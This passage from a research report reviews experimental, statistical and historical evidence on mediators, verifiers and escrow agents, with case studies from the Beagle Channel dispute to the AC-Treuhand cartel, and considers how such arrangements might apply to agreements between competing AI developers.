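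The evidence that these suggestions created joint value is weaker. Hale and Gratch added up the points both sides earned, counting a failed negotiation as zero, and tested whether the AI's advantage over human mediators grew when the two sides' priorities differed more. It did for the sellers' points (p = 0.04), but the result for the joint total fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't establish that an AI mediator helps the parties create more value than they would without one.

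The negative emotion in the sellers' messages also fell when the AI stepped in, from 0.24 just before to 0.18 just after on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. Another AI model scored the messages, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness.

The human and AI mediators could both see the priorities that each side had entered before the dispute began, so they did not have to persuade anyone to reveal them. The sellers had no reason to misstate their priorities, because their bonus depended on getting what they said they wanted. The AI therefore showed skill at combining known preferences. A mediator between AI developers would need this skill if, for example, one developer cared most about its release date and another about access to computing power. But the mediator would first have to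 learn those priorities from developers that might gain by misstating them.

### Confiding in an AI after the deal

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested an AI mediator that did have to ask for private information. In the experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain, which a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In half of the design, whatever the pair agreed was final, as in ordinary practice. In the other half, once a pair had a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it.

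Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. The AI kept the original price in 73 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It added terms that the parties had seldom discussed, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. All of its proposals contained terms besides the price, compared with only 12 of the 75 original deals. Participants who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the others, and judged the agreement fairer.

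The timing explains why people could safely be candid. A buyer who needs the domain for an imminent launch hides the deadline while the price is still open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed and can't change unless both sides agree, the buyer can mention the deadline without risking a higher price. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang that found the same pattern. Suppliers who knew which location a buyer preferred recommended it 42% of the time before the auction that set the price, and 94% of the time after winning the auction.

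Earlier software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal reached a better one. Those systems relied on numerical preferences stated before the negotiation and required the two sides to start bargaining again. A language model can collect people's current preferences and draft the new terms itself.

Some of the gain in satisfaction may come from the attention people received in an interview, which the comparison group did not have. The study measured how people felt about their agreements but did not calculate what the new terms were worth. The high rate of acceptance is better evidence, since anyone who thought a proposal made them worse off could keep the original deal.

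This procedure avoids the incentive constraint instead of solving it. The developers in the computing example cannot agree on a division because each may be hiding its strength, and a mediator that starts work only after they have agreed cannot help them with that. But once developers had settled on caps for computing power, they could tell an AI in confidence which testing dates or reporting rules would suit them, and it could look for changes to the rest of the agreement that both preferred. Sharing secrets would be riskier for them than for the buyer of a web domain, because they would negotiate again when the caps came up for renewal, and a secret that is harmless to a developer after one deal may weaken its position in the next.

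Private interviews before talks begin may also help. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared an AI with professional human mediators in preparing people for a dispute between roommates. Participants reported broadly similar benefits from both. These were short-term impressions of the preparation, so they provide little evidence about whether the disputes would have ended in agreement.

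### AI agents that hand over their moves

The AI agents studied by Tewolde and colleagues had no private information, since they all knew every payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the action mediator described earlier got them 70% of the way to full cooperation. Binding contracts for payments between the agents got them 80% of the way, repeated play with the same partner 59%, and letting agents see a new partner's record at most 32%.

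Earnings with the mediator varied widely around the average. The four stronger models earned between 76% and 87%, while GPT-4o earned 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate even after working out that delegating was best. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned most, cooperation under the mediator became complete. The agents also wrote usable rules for the mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game of trust, 80–89% of the proposed rules made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, though the share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games.

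These results support the theory of action mediators when the agents can understand the rules and have no outside options. The results do not extend to an AI mediator that can only give advice.

### Stakes, experience and conduct after signing

The stakes in these experiments were low. In both studies of AI mediators, a participant could earn a bonus of at most $3. Larger stakes would give negotiators more reason to work out their best strategy, which could help or hurt mediation. Weak players in the Columbia experiment would have gained by being more honest with the computer, while honest strong players would have gained by accepting fewer equal splits.

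The relationships were also short. The Columbia subjects met a new anonymous partner in every round, and the buyers and sellers dealt with each other once. Their honesty improved very slightly over a session. Developers that negotiate for years could learn how a mediator behaves, and a professional mediator could build a reputation for walking away when it says it will. But repeated recommendations would make concealment harder, as noted earlier. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which effect would be larger.

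Participants also did not have to keep any promises after the negotiation. In the Columbia experiment, the computer automatically paid out the division they had accepted. No domain was transferred, and no buyer had to return a jersey. The AI agents that delegated could not take back their moves. So no participant could accept terms and then secretly break them, as a developer could.

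## Statistics on international mediation

States in a crisis have far more at stake than the subjects of a laboratory experiment, and they can break their promises. Political scientists have recorded hundreds of international crises since 1918 and compare those with a mediator to those without. Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) found in *Mediating International Crises* that crises with a mediator more often ended in compromise and agreement, and that tensions tended to fall in the longer term. About 30% of the crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator at some point.

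When a mediated crisis ends in a settlement, the mediation may not have caused it. States and third parties choose which crises get a mediator, and their choice depends partly on how likely they think a settlement is.

### What researchers count

Many of these studies use one of two datasets. The International Crisis Behavior project covers crises since 1918. *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises* (Wilkenfeld and Quinn, 2019) defines a crisis as a situation in which a state faces a greater threat to its basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of violence. The other dataset, SHERFACS, follows 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984 and divides each into phases, such as before, during and after the use of force, so researchers can compare phases of the same dispute.

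Researchers define "mediation" more broadly than we do here, and they usually distinguish three styles. In *facilitation*, the third party keeps the sides talking and passes information between them, whether or not it also keeps confidences. In *formulation*, it structures the talks and proposes solutions. In *manipulation*, it uses rewards and threats to push the sides towards a deal. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model combines facilitation and formulation but cannot reward or threaten the sides.

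Results also depend heavily on what counts as success. In a 1996 study using SHERFACS, the political scientist William Dixon counted any phase that ended in some sort of agreement, and found that mediation made this more likely. Fey and Ramsay objected that Dixon's successes included partial agreements, disputes that faded without either side acting, and disputes that a larger conflict absorbed. They repeated the analysis, counting only phases in which the dispute ended. Mediation was associated with a doubling of the odds of success by Dixon's measure, which would raise a one-in-three chance to one in two, but with only about a 12% increase in the odds by the stricter measure, which could easily be due to chance.

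### How selection can mislead

Suppose there are 200 disputes, half easy to settle and half hard. A mediator raises the chance of settlement by ten percentage points in both kinds, but mediators mostly go to the hard ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Settled with a mediator | Settled without a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard disputes | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
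| All disputes | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that mediators do harm. The opposite error is also possible. If mediators had no effect but took 80 of the easy disputes and 20 of the hard ones, 68% of their disputes would settle, compared with 32% of the rest.

Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, argued that people give mediators too much credit or too much blame when they ignore how hard a conflict was to settle. Admirers of the 1978 Camp David talks overlook how far Egypt and Israel had already moved towards peace, and critics of the failed mediation in Congo's 1998–2002 war overlook how many states and rebel groups were fighting in it.

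Crises fought partly through proxies, such as armed groups that a state supports, show how large the distortion can be. In preliminary results for 1990–2015, Wilkenfeld and Quinn estimated that a crisis with proxies had a 69% chance of getting a mediator and a 13% chance of ending in a formal agreement. For a crisis without proxies, both figures were 35%. If half of all crises involved proxies and mediation made no difference, these estimates would imply agreements in about 20% of mediated crises and 28% of the others. A researcher who ignored proxies would then wrongly conclude that mediation made agreement less likely. Wilkenfeld and Quinn took proxies into account and found that mediation made agreement more likely.

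In civil wars, rebels whose strength approaches the government's are more likely to get a mediator and also more likely to end the war by a settlement. This selection effect inflates mediators' apparent success. Difficult conflicts attract more mediators overall, but *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021) argues that democratic governments prefer easier cases because their voters may punish them for failing. A comparison of democratic and other mediators could therefore make the democracies look more skilful than they are.

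### Correcting for the choice

Statisticians can compare disputes that look alike in the data, but the data leave out some of what makes a dispute hard to settle, such as a leader's private unwillingness to compromise. A *selection model* is meant to account for these hidden factors by estimating two equations together, one predicting whether a dispute gets a mediator and the other predicting how it ends. If disputes that unexpectedly got a mediator also tended to end unexpectedly well, the model attributes part of their success to a hidden readiness to settle rather than to mediation.

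To separate the two reliably, researchers need something that affects whether a mediator appears but has no other effect on the outcome, such as whether a suitable envoy happened to be free. Such facts are hard to find, and without one, the answer depends on assumptions about how unmeasured factors are distributed.

When Beardsley modelled the choice of mediation, he found that mediation promoted peaceful resolution. Several other factors that had seemed irrelevant in simpler analyses also mattered, including the type of mediator and the balance of power. He also found that parties with more difficult bargaining problems preferred mediators with more potential to be effective. Because these stronger mediators get more of the hard cases, simple comparisons understate their advantage.

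He also found that some parties accept mediation for what he called devious reasons, such as stalling, and that mediation works better without such motives. An AI developer could likewise enter talks on pacing to look responsible, or to slow its rivals while it finished a training run.

### Mediators with their own information

Fey and Ramsay's theory implies that a mediator needs a source of information other than the disputants, at least when the uncertainty is about resolve or the costs of fighting. The most striking evidence that they cite is a 2008 study by the political scientist Burcu Savun. She measured how much a mediator was likely to know by its diplomatic missions in the disputants' territories, its trade with them and its alliances with them. Her selection model produced these estimates:

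| Mediator's information | Chance that mediation takes place | Chance that mediation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Low | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| High | 55.9% | 39.7% |

Savun found that a mediator with high information was about 28 times as likely to succeed as one with none. But her measure combines information with leverage, because a country that trades with a disputant or is allied with it can also put pressure on it. Her results could come from either. The figures also compare mediators with one another, not with unmediated disputes, so they don't support Fey and Ramsay's reading of them as evidence that uninformed mediators do no better than direct negotiations.

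Fey and Ramsay's own test matches their theory more closely. They put third parties that acted as go-betweens before any fact-finding in one group, and those that arbitrated or brought about negotiations (which SHERFACS calls conciliation) in another. They then compared phases of the same dispute, which controls for anything that stays constant throughout it, such as the countries involved, but not for changes over time. If both sides grow tired of fighting and then call a mediator, the effect of their fatigue will still look like an effect of mediation.

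The table shows how much each activity multiplied the odds that a dispute ended. The 95% ranges follow from Fey and Ramsay's standard errors.

| What third parties did | Change in the odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified issues or provided a meeting place | × 2.9 | 1.3 to 6.1 |
| Acted as go-between, with no earlier fact-finding | × 1.5 | 0.6 to 3.6 |
| Arbitrated or brought about negotiations | × 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.8 |

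Fey and Ramsay's estimate for go-betweens without independent information is not statistically significant, and they concluded that such go-betweens have no effect. That conclusion is too strong, because the data are compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds of an ending to more than a tripling. This range almost entirely overlaps with the range for arbitration and conciliation. The largest estimate is for work close to a facilitator's, which suggests that contact helps, although adversaries who agree to meet may already be close to settling.

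The test also does not separate disputes about strength from disputes about resolve. In theory, such a go-between can help with the first kind but not the second, so an average over both cannot show whether the theory is right.

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who gets a mediator. Wilkenfeld and colleagues ran simulations loosely based on the 1981 border dispute between Ecuador and Peru, with 212 University of Maryland undergraduates. Pairs of students negotiated by computer, and outcomes could range from a return to the pre-crisis situation to all-out war. Some pairs had no mediator. Others had a research assistant as mediator, who could relay messages and act as a sounding board but could not see the private payoffs on each student's screen. A third group had a mediator who could also change the payoffs through simulated sanctions, foreign aid and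 arms sales.

Pairs of students with either kind of mediator reached agreement more often than pairs with none. Only mediators who could reward and punish shortened the crisis and increased what the students gained from ending it, and the others may have reduced the average gain. Mediators did not raise the rate of agreement in the experiment by Casella and colleagues, but players there could only divide a fixed sum. The simulation is good evidence that leverage helps, but weaker evidence about information, because no mediator in it was well informed and had no leverage.

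That combination is the most relevant one for AI, because an embedded evaluator might know a lot about a developer's models but have nothing to offer or threaten the developer with. Research on civil wars comes a little closer to this case. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that experienced diplomats who know the country and its combatants are more effective, partly because they know enough to recognise when a combatant is misrepresenting the facts. This knowledge belongs to the diplomat rather than to a powerful state, although experienced diplomats may also be better negotiators.

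### Quick settlements and lasting peace

A mediator who secures an agreement with aid or threats may not be able to sustain them. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared the three styles of mediation in crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did the most to increase the chance of a formal agreement and calm the crisis, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension lastingly. They recommended that mediators use a balance of styles. A literature review by Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, EBA (2017), found a similar pattern across many studies, in which coercive mediation produced agreements faster but sometimes made them less durable.

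One explanation, offered in *Agreement without Peace?* (Beardsley, 2008), is that mediation helps the parties find a settlement that suits both of them but can also create artificial incentives to sign. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, they may no longer want the agreement, and the commitment problem described earlier then returns a few years later.

According to Pospieszna and Schneider (2011), Beardsley found that mediated conflicts were less likely to recur in the first few years and more likely to recur in the long run. In his 2011 book, he estimates that mediation loses its effect after about four and a half years. Pospieszna and Schneider contrast this with a 1999 study by Suzanne Werner, who found that mediation had no effect on how long peace lasts after a war.

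Both findings can be right. In an invented example, an unmediated peace has a 5% risk of breaking down every year, while a mediated peace has a 2% risk in each of the first four years and an 8% risk in each later year.

| Years since the agreement | Mediated peace still holding | Unmediated peace still holding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 81% |
| 8 | 66% | 66% |
| 12 | 47% | 54% |

A study that checked only whether peace had survived eight years would find that mediation made no difference. To detect a change like this, a statistical model has to let the effect of mediation vary over time. Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* uses such a model, a nonproportional Cox model, according to The National's review of the book.

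Mediated agreements can also look fragile even if mediation weakened none of them, because mediators help settle harder disputes. Suppose 50 easy disputes would settle without help, and 10% of those settlements would later collapse. With mediators, 25 hard disputes also settle, and 40% of those settlements collapse. In total, 15 of the 75 settlements collapse, so the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the number of lasting settlements rises from 45 to 60. Beardsley makes the stronger claim that mediation can leave an agreement less durable than the one the same parties would have reached alone. Proving this would require knowing what those parties would have done without a mediator, which is the selection problem again.

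Even a temporary peace may be worth having. A review in The National quotes Beardsley's concession that mediation "can be strictly better" for everyone than escalating hostilities. The review calls continuing oversight by an outsider his most important recommendation, but adds that few outsiders have the resources or the will to provide it.

A government could offer AI developers computing power or public contracts in return for pacing their development. The evidence on wars suggests that this kind of leverage might get an agreement signed quickly, but that the agreement would be at risk once the offers ended or a rival caught up. A few years of restraint could still be valuable if the parties used them to develop ways to verify compliance. If they did not, a developer that had lost its lead in the meantime could end up worse off than if it had refused to sign.

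Leverage does not fully explain why some mediators are more effective than others. Duursma (2017), in *Partnering to make peace*, examined all mediation efforts in African civil wars from 1960 to 2012 and found evidence that African third parties were more effective than those from outside Africa. African mediators have probably had less money and military force than the major powers, so something else must have made up for it. They may have known the parties better, or the parties may have seen them as more legitimate.

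### Biased and neutral mediators

The statistics are much less clear about bias. Kydd's theory predicts that a side will believe a warning only from a mediator that favours it. Other researchers have argued that biased mediators generally do better than neutral ones in civil wars, while Rauchhaus and others found an advantage for impartiality. *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee 2013) may explain part of the disagreement. In Lee's analyses, the combined level of a mediator's impartiality and its interest in the dispute affected the chance of success, but neither did on its own. On that view, an impartial mediator with no interest in the outcome has no great advantage over a partial one that cares about it.

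Part of the difficulty is measuring information separately from bias. In Savun's data, an alliance with one disputant raises a mediator's information score, but most people would also take it as a sign of bias. If such mediators succeed, the reason could be what they know, whom they favour or the pressure they can apply. A direct test of Kydd's theory would also need to record which side received the mediator's warning and whether the mediator favoured that side.

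Crescenzi and colleagues add that information about disputes becomes more accurate as more countries become democratic. If so, a mediator's credibility depends partly on how easily others can check what it says. The statistics give developers little reason to rule out every mediator with ties to a rival.

### Newer evidence from civil wars

Most recent studies concern civil wars, because crises between states have become rare. Much of the earlier research suggested that outside intervention makes civil wars longer. *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars* (Regan and Aydin, 2005) argued that earlier models had left out mediation, and found that mediation strongly affected how long a war was likely to last.

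*The effectiveness of mediation and peacekeeping for ending conflict* (Clayton and Dorussen, 2022) used selection models, among other methods, to study mediation alongside peacekeeping. It found that mediation was the key to halting hostilities and found no evidence that peacekeeping ends conflicts on its own. After the Cold War, however, mediation worked better when accompanied by "transformative" peacekeeping, the more ambitious kind that tries to change conditions in the country.

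Clayton and Dorussen see peacekeepers as a valuable source of independent information for mediators. Peacekeepers are therefore the nearest equivalent in these data to a verifier, and the result suggests that a mediator and a verifier could achieve more together than either could alone. But peacekeepers also protect people and separate armies, so the benefit may not come from information. Beardsley, Cunningham and White (2019), in *Mediation, Peacekeeping, and the Severity of Civil War*, argue that mediation and peacekeeping also strengthen each other's ability to reduce violence while a war continues.

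Ruhe (2021), in *Impeding fatal violence through third-party diplomacy*, analysed battle deaths month by month, on the theory that adversaries judge each other's trustworthiness by how they fight as well as how they negotiate. With monthly figures, researchers can check whether a lull began before the mediator arrived, which they cannot do with a single record for a whole war. They still cannot tell from these figures whether both sides had already decided to stop.

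None of these studies assigns mediators to wars at random, and no future study is likely to. Mediation probably helps to end fighting, since the effect remains after several different attempts to correct for selection, but its size is much less certain.

### Unrecorded conversations and an AI race

The datasets cover only what outsiders can observe about mediation. One on civil wars records who mediated, when the effort began and ended, the mediator's strategy, the number of previous attempts, and the situation after two and five years, but not what each side told the mediator in confidence. If a mediator persuaded a strong side to accept an equal split by hiding its rival's weakness, as in the scheme of Hörner and colleagues, the data would show only that mediation took place and the sides settled. They would show the same if the mediator had bullied both sides into signing. The statistics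 therefore cannot confirm or refute the theory's account of why confidentiality matters.

Applying the results to AI developers adds further uncertainty, because the findings do not always hold from one historical period to the next. Wilkenfeld and Quinn found that mediation was more effective at reducing violence in crises within a long-running conflict, which is the closest match to a continuing rivalry between developers. That advantage was strong during the Cold War and absent afterwards. They attribute the change partly to a rise in ambiguous or deniable action short of open war. Secret training runs would make it similarly hard to tell who did what.

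Companies could also find it easier to reach agreement than states do. Courts and regulators can enforce their agreements, and their executives and engineers often know one another, so a mediator who only restores contact would help them less than one would help hostile governments.

A war usually gives both sides a reason to stop, since each keeps losing soldiers and money. A developer in an AI race, by contrast, may be earning more revenue each month and may expect the worst harm, if it comes, to be sudden and fall mostly on others. Mediators in wars often succeed when the parties are exhausted, but AI developers may never reach that point before an accident.

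## Case histories: neutral parties between states and between firms

Case histories can supply some details that datasets on mediation omit, such as what each side told a third party in private and what the third party did with it. In the first two cases, the Vatican and Algeria mediated between hostile governments. In the third, the United Nations and Türkiye helped two countries at war run joint inspections of grain ships. The last two cases involve competing firms. A Swiss consultancy policed a chemical cartel, and an American non-profit pools safety data from airlines.

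### The Vatican in the Beagle Channel dispute

Argentina and Chile both claimed three barren islands near the southern tip of South America. An 1881 treaty gave Chile all the islands south of the Beagle Channel but did not specify where the channel ended in the east. By the 1970s the law of the sea had changed, and whoever owned the islands might also control the ocean for up to 200 miles around them.

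The two countries tried arbitration first. In 1977 a court of five judges, acting for the British Crown, awarded the islands to Chile. Both countries had agreed in advance to accept the award, but nobody could make Argentina comply, and in January 1978 it declared the award void. The countries then held direct talks through a joint commission, which spent six months on the boundary and made no progress on the central questions (Laudy, *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*). When the commission's deadline passed in October, both countries mobilised. In December their foreign ministers agreed within minutes that the Pope should mediate, but Argentina's ruling junta stripped its president of authority the same day, and the agreement collapsed.

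By one account, Argentina planned to invade Chile on 22 December and bad weather delayed the attack by a day. On the morning of the 23rd, Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré. The Vatican knew of the danger independently of the two governments. Its ambassador in Buenos Aires had learned of the invasion plan, and the US ambassador to Chile had passed on American intelligence that the attack was imminent. Samoré crossed the Andes four times in two weeks, and on 8 January 1979 both countries signed a request for mediation. He had added to the request a promise to renounce force and withdraw troops, which he showed the two sides only when they arrived to sign.

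The mediation in Rome resembled the theorists' model of mediation in several ways. Samoré met each delegation separately, questioned it at length and passed on little of what he heard. He promised that no concession would bind anyone until the final treaty, and his team removed inflammatory language from proposals before forwarding them. Laudy calls him an "informational escrow", because each side could tell him how flexible it was without the other side using that against it.

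In December 1980, the Pope presented a proposal whose terms his team had worked out in secret. Chile would keep the islands, Argentina would get limited facilities on them, and the two countries would share resources in a large area of ocean. Chile soon accepted. *Beagle Channel Dispute* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1981) reports that Argentina communicated its rejection on 25 March. Laudy instead describes a note of serious objections on 17 March and no formal reply. One Chilean negotiator thought the mediators had misread Argentina, perhaps because one of its delegates had privately expressed views his government did not share. Mediators who rely on confidential conversations can be misled even when no one intends to mislead them.

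Better information would probably not have produced a settlement at that point. In Laudy's analysis, the junta insisted on getting some islands, Chile would not give up any, and each side preferred having no deal to the least the other would accept. This seems to conflict with Fearon's argument that a bargain better than war should exist, but a settlement could have been good for Argentina and still have led to its leaders' removal. The Argentine president reportedly told the Pope's ambassador that extremists in the junta would replace him if he did not order the invasion. A chief executive whose board would dismiss them for slowing down has a similar problem, and a mediator's discretion does little to solve it.

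The junta lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. In 1983, a Chilean negotiator and an Argentine ambassador met in The Hague and sketched a simpler trade. Argentina would give up the islands and the facilities, and Chile its share of Argentina's ocean zone. An elected Argentine government that wanted a quick settlement took office that December, and the two countries did most of the remaining work in direct talks. In June 1984 the Vatican submitted what it called its last proposal and warned that rejecting it would end the mediation. Both sides accepted and signed a treaty that November. Muzas (2023), in *A Bottle of Wisdom, a Barrel of Prudence*, notes that they remain at peace.

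The case is strong evidence that a mediator without an army can stop a war. Every negotiator Laudy interviewed thought the two countries would have fought that winter if the Vatican had not stepped in, and the invasion plans support that view. The case is much weaker evidence that confidential questioning helps. Laudy judged that Samoré's technique impressed the negotiators but did not noticeably change or speed up the outcome. After 1979, the Vatican helped mainly by keeping the two sides talking through two further crises until Argentina's politics changed.

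The Pope had influence as mediator between Argentina and Chile because both populations were overwhelmingly Catholic. The Church organised peace rallies and special masses in support of the talks, and the Pope's envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, sometimes criticised the two countries' leaders in the press. The Pope could not force either government to sign, but he could make it politically damaging to walk out. No organisation now has comparable standing with the staff and customers of rival AI developers.

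### Algeria and the release of the American hostages

Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and President Carter froze Iranian assets in response. A year later Iran still held 52 Americans and the United States still held billions of dollars of Iranian money. An exchange was possible in principle, but whichever government went first risked getting nothing in return. The two had also broken off diplomatic relations, and Iran refused to negotiate with American officials face to face.

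Iran and the United States both asked Algeria to act as intermediary. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) says Algeria consulted each government about the commitments that government was willing to make, within four points set by Iran's parliament. Algeria then issued the terms on 19 January 1981 as its own declaration, based on "formal adherences" it had received from the two sides. Each government thus gave its commitments to Algeria, and neither had to negotiate or sign alongside the other. The published text lists the commitments but not what either side told Algeria during the consultations, so readers cannot tell how much Algeria held back.

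Parallel undertakings of this kind help each side avoid being seen to make concessions to an enemy, but they do not settle who goes first. For that, Algeria used escrow, in which a neutral party holds an asset until an agreed condition is met. Under the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*, the two sides were to choose a central bank that would hold the money in the name of Algeria's central bank and act on Algerian instructions. On 20 January, the United States had Iranian assets moved from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the foreign branches of American banks to such an account at the Bank of England, according to an award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986).

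Iran would receive the money only after Algeria certified that the hostages had left the country. Until then, both governments could see that neither of them controlled the money. Algeria had to verify only the departure of 52 people, which was hard to fake. The arrangement also divided responsibility for the funds between one institution that held them and another that gave the orders.

The hostages left Iran that day. The financial settlement was more complicated. One of the opinions in the 1986 case at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal describes the accords as a reciprocal deal in two stages. The United States first lifted the freeze so that more than $7.955 billion in cash, gold and securities could be transferred, and Iran then paid off its loans from groups of banks. A later Tribunal ruling states that $3.667 billion, or 46% of the $7.955 billion, went from the Bank of England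 back to the Federal Reserve Bank. The 1986 case was about what to do with the money left after the loans were repaid. By then the dispute was before an arbitrator and no longer put anyone's life at risk.

Escrow suited this bargain because the main exchange took place once, within hours, and involved things that a third party could hold or count. In the same declaration, the United States pledged not to intervene, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs. No deposit secured that pledge, and one would have been hard to design because intervention can be covert and the pledge has no end date.

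AI developers could use escrow for a similar one-off exchange, such as computing credits in return for delaying a release. Pacing is more like the pledge on intervention. A deposit could still back it, as in the earlier example of a developer that might resume racing after a year, but the deposit would have to stay in place as long as the promise did. Someone would also have to certify every month that no breach had occurred, which is harder than certifying that a plane has left.

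### The Black Sea Grain Initiative

Russia's invasion in February 2022 cut off Ukraine's grain exports by sea. Ukraine feared that opening a route through its mined waters would expose its ports to attack, and Russia feared that merchant ships would bring in weapons. In July the United Nations and Türkiye brokered a deal to restart exports from three ports.

Ukraine and Russia each signed separately with Türkiye and the UN rather than with each other, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Agreement to export Ukrainian grain, unblock ports signed in Istanbul* (2022). The copy in the Peace Agreements Database, *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, names Russia as a party, although the signatures are those of Ukrainian and Turkish ministers, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres as witness. The arrangement resembles Algeria's, except that the UN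 and Türkiye held no assets that either side would lose by leaving.

Russia and Ukraine relied on inspection instead. Ukraine kept full control of its ports, and Russian warships could not escort the grain ships. A Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, with staff from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN, monitored the traffic. According to UkrAgroConsult's *The grain treaty will be valid for 120 days*, inspection teams had to check every participating commercial vessel in harbours that Türkiye chose near the entrance to its straits. The United Nations explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that inspectors from all four parties boarded the ships to compare the cargo and crew with what the centre had been told.

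The arrangement worked because almost nothing about a grain ship is confidential. Russia did not have to trust a neutral inspector's report because its own officials could look into the hold, and Ukraine had people on the same team. In this report's terms, the UN and Türkiye acted as facilitators in the centre's discussions and shared the verifier's job with Russia and Ukraine. Competing AI developers could not inspect each other's training runs in the same way without revealing their methods, and inspectors of nuclear warheads face the same difficulty.

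Joint inspection also gave each side a way to obstruct the deal without breaking it. Ships could not move faster than the teams could check them, and Ukraine accused Russia of delaying inspections on purpose.

The deal moved more than 32 million tonnes of food in nearly a year, according to Global Issues in *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023). But it ran for only 120 days at a time, so Russia had regular opportunities to reconsider. Russia suspended its participation for a few days in October 2022 after an attack on its fleet, later agreed only to shorter extensions, and refused to renew in July 2023.

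Russia's stated reason was that it had not received its side of the bargain. Along with the grain deal, the UN had signed a memorandum with Russia on access to world markets for Russian food and fertiliser. Mamul.am's *UN welcomes new centre to put Ukraine grain exports deal into motion* (2022) mentions this memorandum alongside the grain initiative. The UN could promise to work for that access but could not deliver it, because the deal left Western sanctions in place, and banks, insurers and shipping companies made their own decisions about Russian business.

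Whether the complaint was sincere or a pretext, the inspections could not have prevented the collapse, because they were meant to reassure Russia about what the ships carried and Russia left for other reasons. In the theory's terms, the inspectors dealt with unobserved conduct, but the participation constraint was not met. Parallel deals make such a failure more likely when one side's reward depends on people who have not agreed to anything. For example, an AI developer that accepted a cap in return for government contracts would depend on a legislature that might refuse to fund them.

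### AC-Treuhand and the chemical cartels

From 1971 to the end of 1999, the main European producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, secretly fixed prices and divided up their market. The European Commission, in *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003), called it the longest-lasting cartel it had uncovered. No court would enforce such an agreement, and each member could gain by quietly selling more than its share. The members hired an outsider to help with this problem, which rivals face in any unenforceable agreement.

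Fides, a Swiss firm, did this work until 1993, when the consultancy AC-Treuhand took over. The producers' agreement set each member's market share. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003), an independent body closely monitored detailed sales data, and members that departed from their intended shares had to pay compensation or give up customers. In *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), the Court of First Instance said the consultancy admitted that it had kept members' copies of the founding agreements in its safe, had calculated until 1995 or 1996 how far each member strayed from its quota, and had repaid travel expenses so that the meetings left no trace in the producers' accounts. The Commission also described "pink" and "red" papers listing the agreed market shares, which nobody could take out of AC-Treuhand's offices.

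European competition lawyers call a firm like AC-Treuhand a "cartel facilitator". In this report's terms, it was mainly a verifier and also a keeper of secrets. Its role as a peacemaker is disputed. The Commission found that it had mediated conflicts and proposed market shares. AC-Treuhand replied that its employee had done little more than welcome people to meetings and announce the lunch break.

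In the economics of cartels, pooling confidential sales reports can help members tell cheating from a fall in demand. Suppose three producers agree to divide a market of 1,000 tonnes into 400, 300 and 300, and the first sells only 350. Demand may have fallen to 875 tonnes, in which case 350 is still its agreed 40%. Or the third producer may have taken 50 tonnes of its sales, in which case the market is still 1,000 tonnes and the first producer's share has dropped to 35%. If the first producer knows only its own sales, it cannot tell which has happened, and it may start a price war when the only cause was lower demand. An outsider can prevent this confusion by collecting the sales reports and announcing the total.

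The total does not show which producer cheated, because either of the other two could have taken the customers. The outsider, who has all three figures, can name the third producer and work out what it owes. But the third producer would prefer to report 300 tonnes instead of 350, so someone also has to check the reports. AC-Treuhand stated that another company audited the producers' sales figures every three to six months.

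Theory also gives a reason to keep each member's figures from the others. A producer that knows a rival is short of stock, or about to receive a large order, can choose the most profitable moment to cheat. It is less able to do so if it sees only the total and its own share. A mediator helps in the game of chicken for a related reason, since each player is more willing to follow the mediator's advice when it doesn't know what the other has been told.

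AC-Treuhand said that its statistics showed each peroxide producer the total and its own share but nothing about its competitors. But it also said that the producers were exchanging detailed sales and price figures by fax and in working groups. The peroxide cartel therefore shows that audits and compensation can support an agreement for a long time, but not that the members needed to keep their figures from one another.

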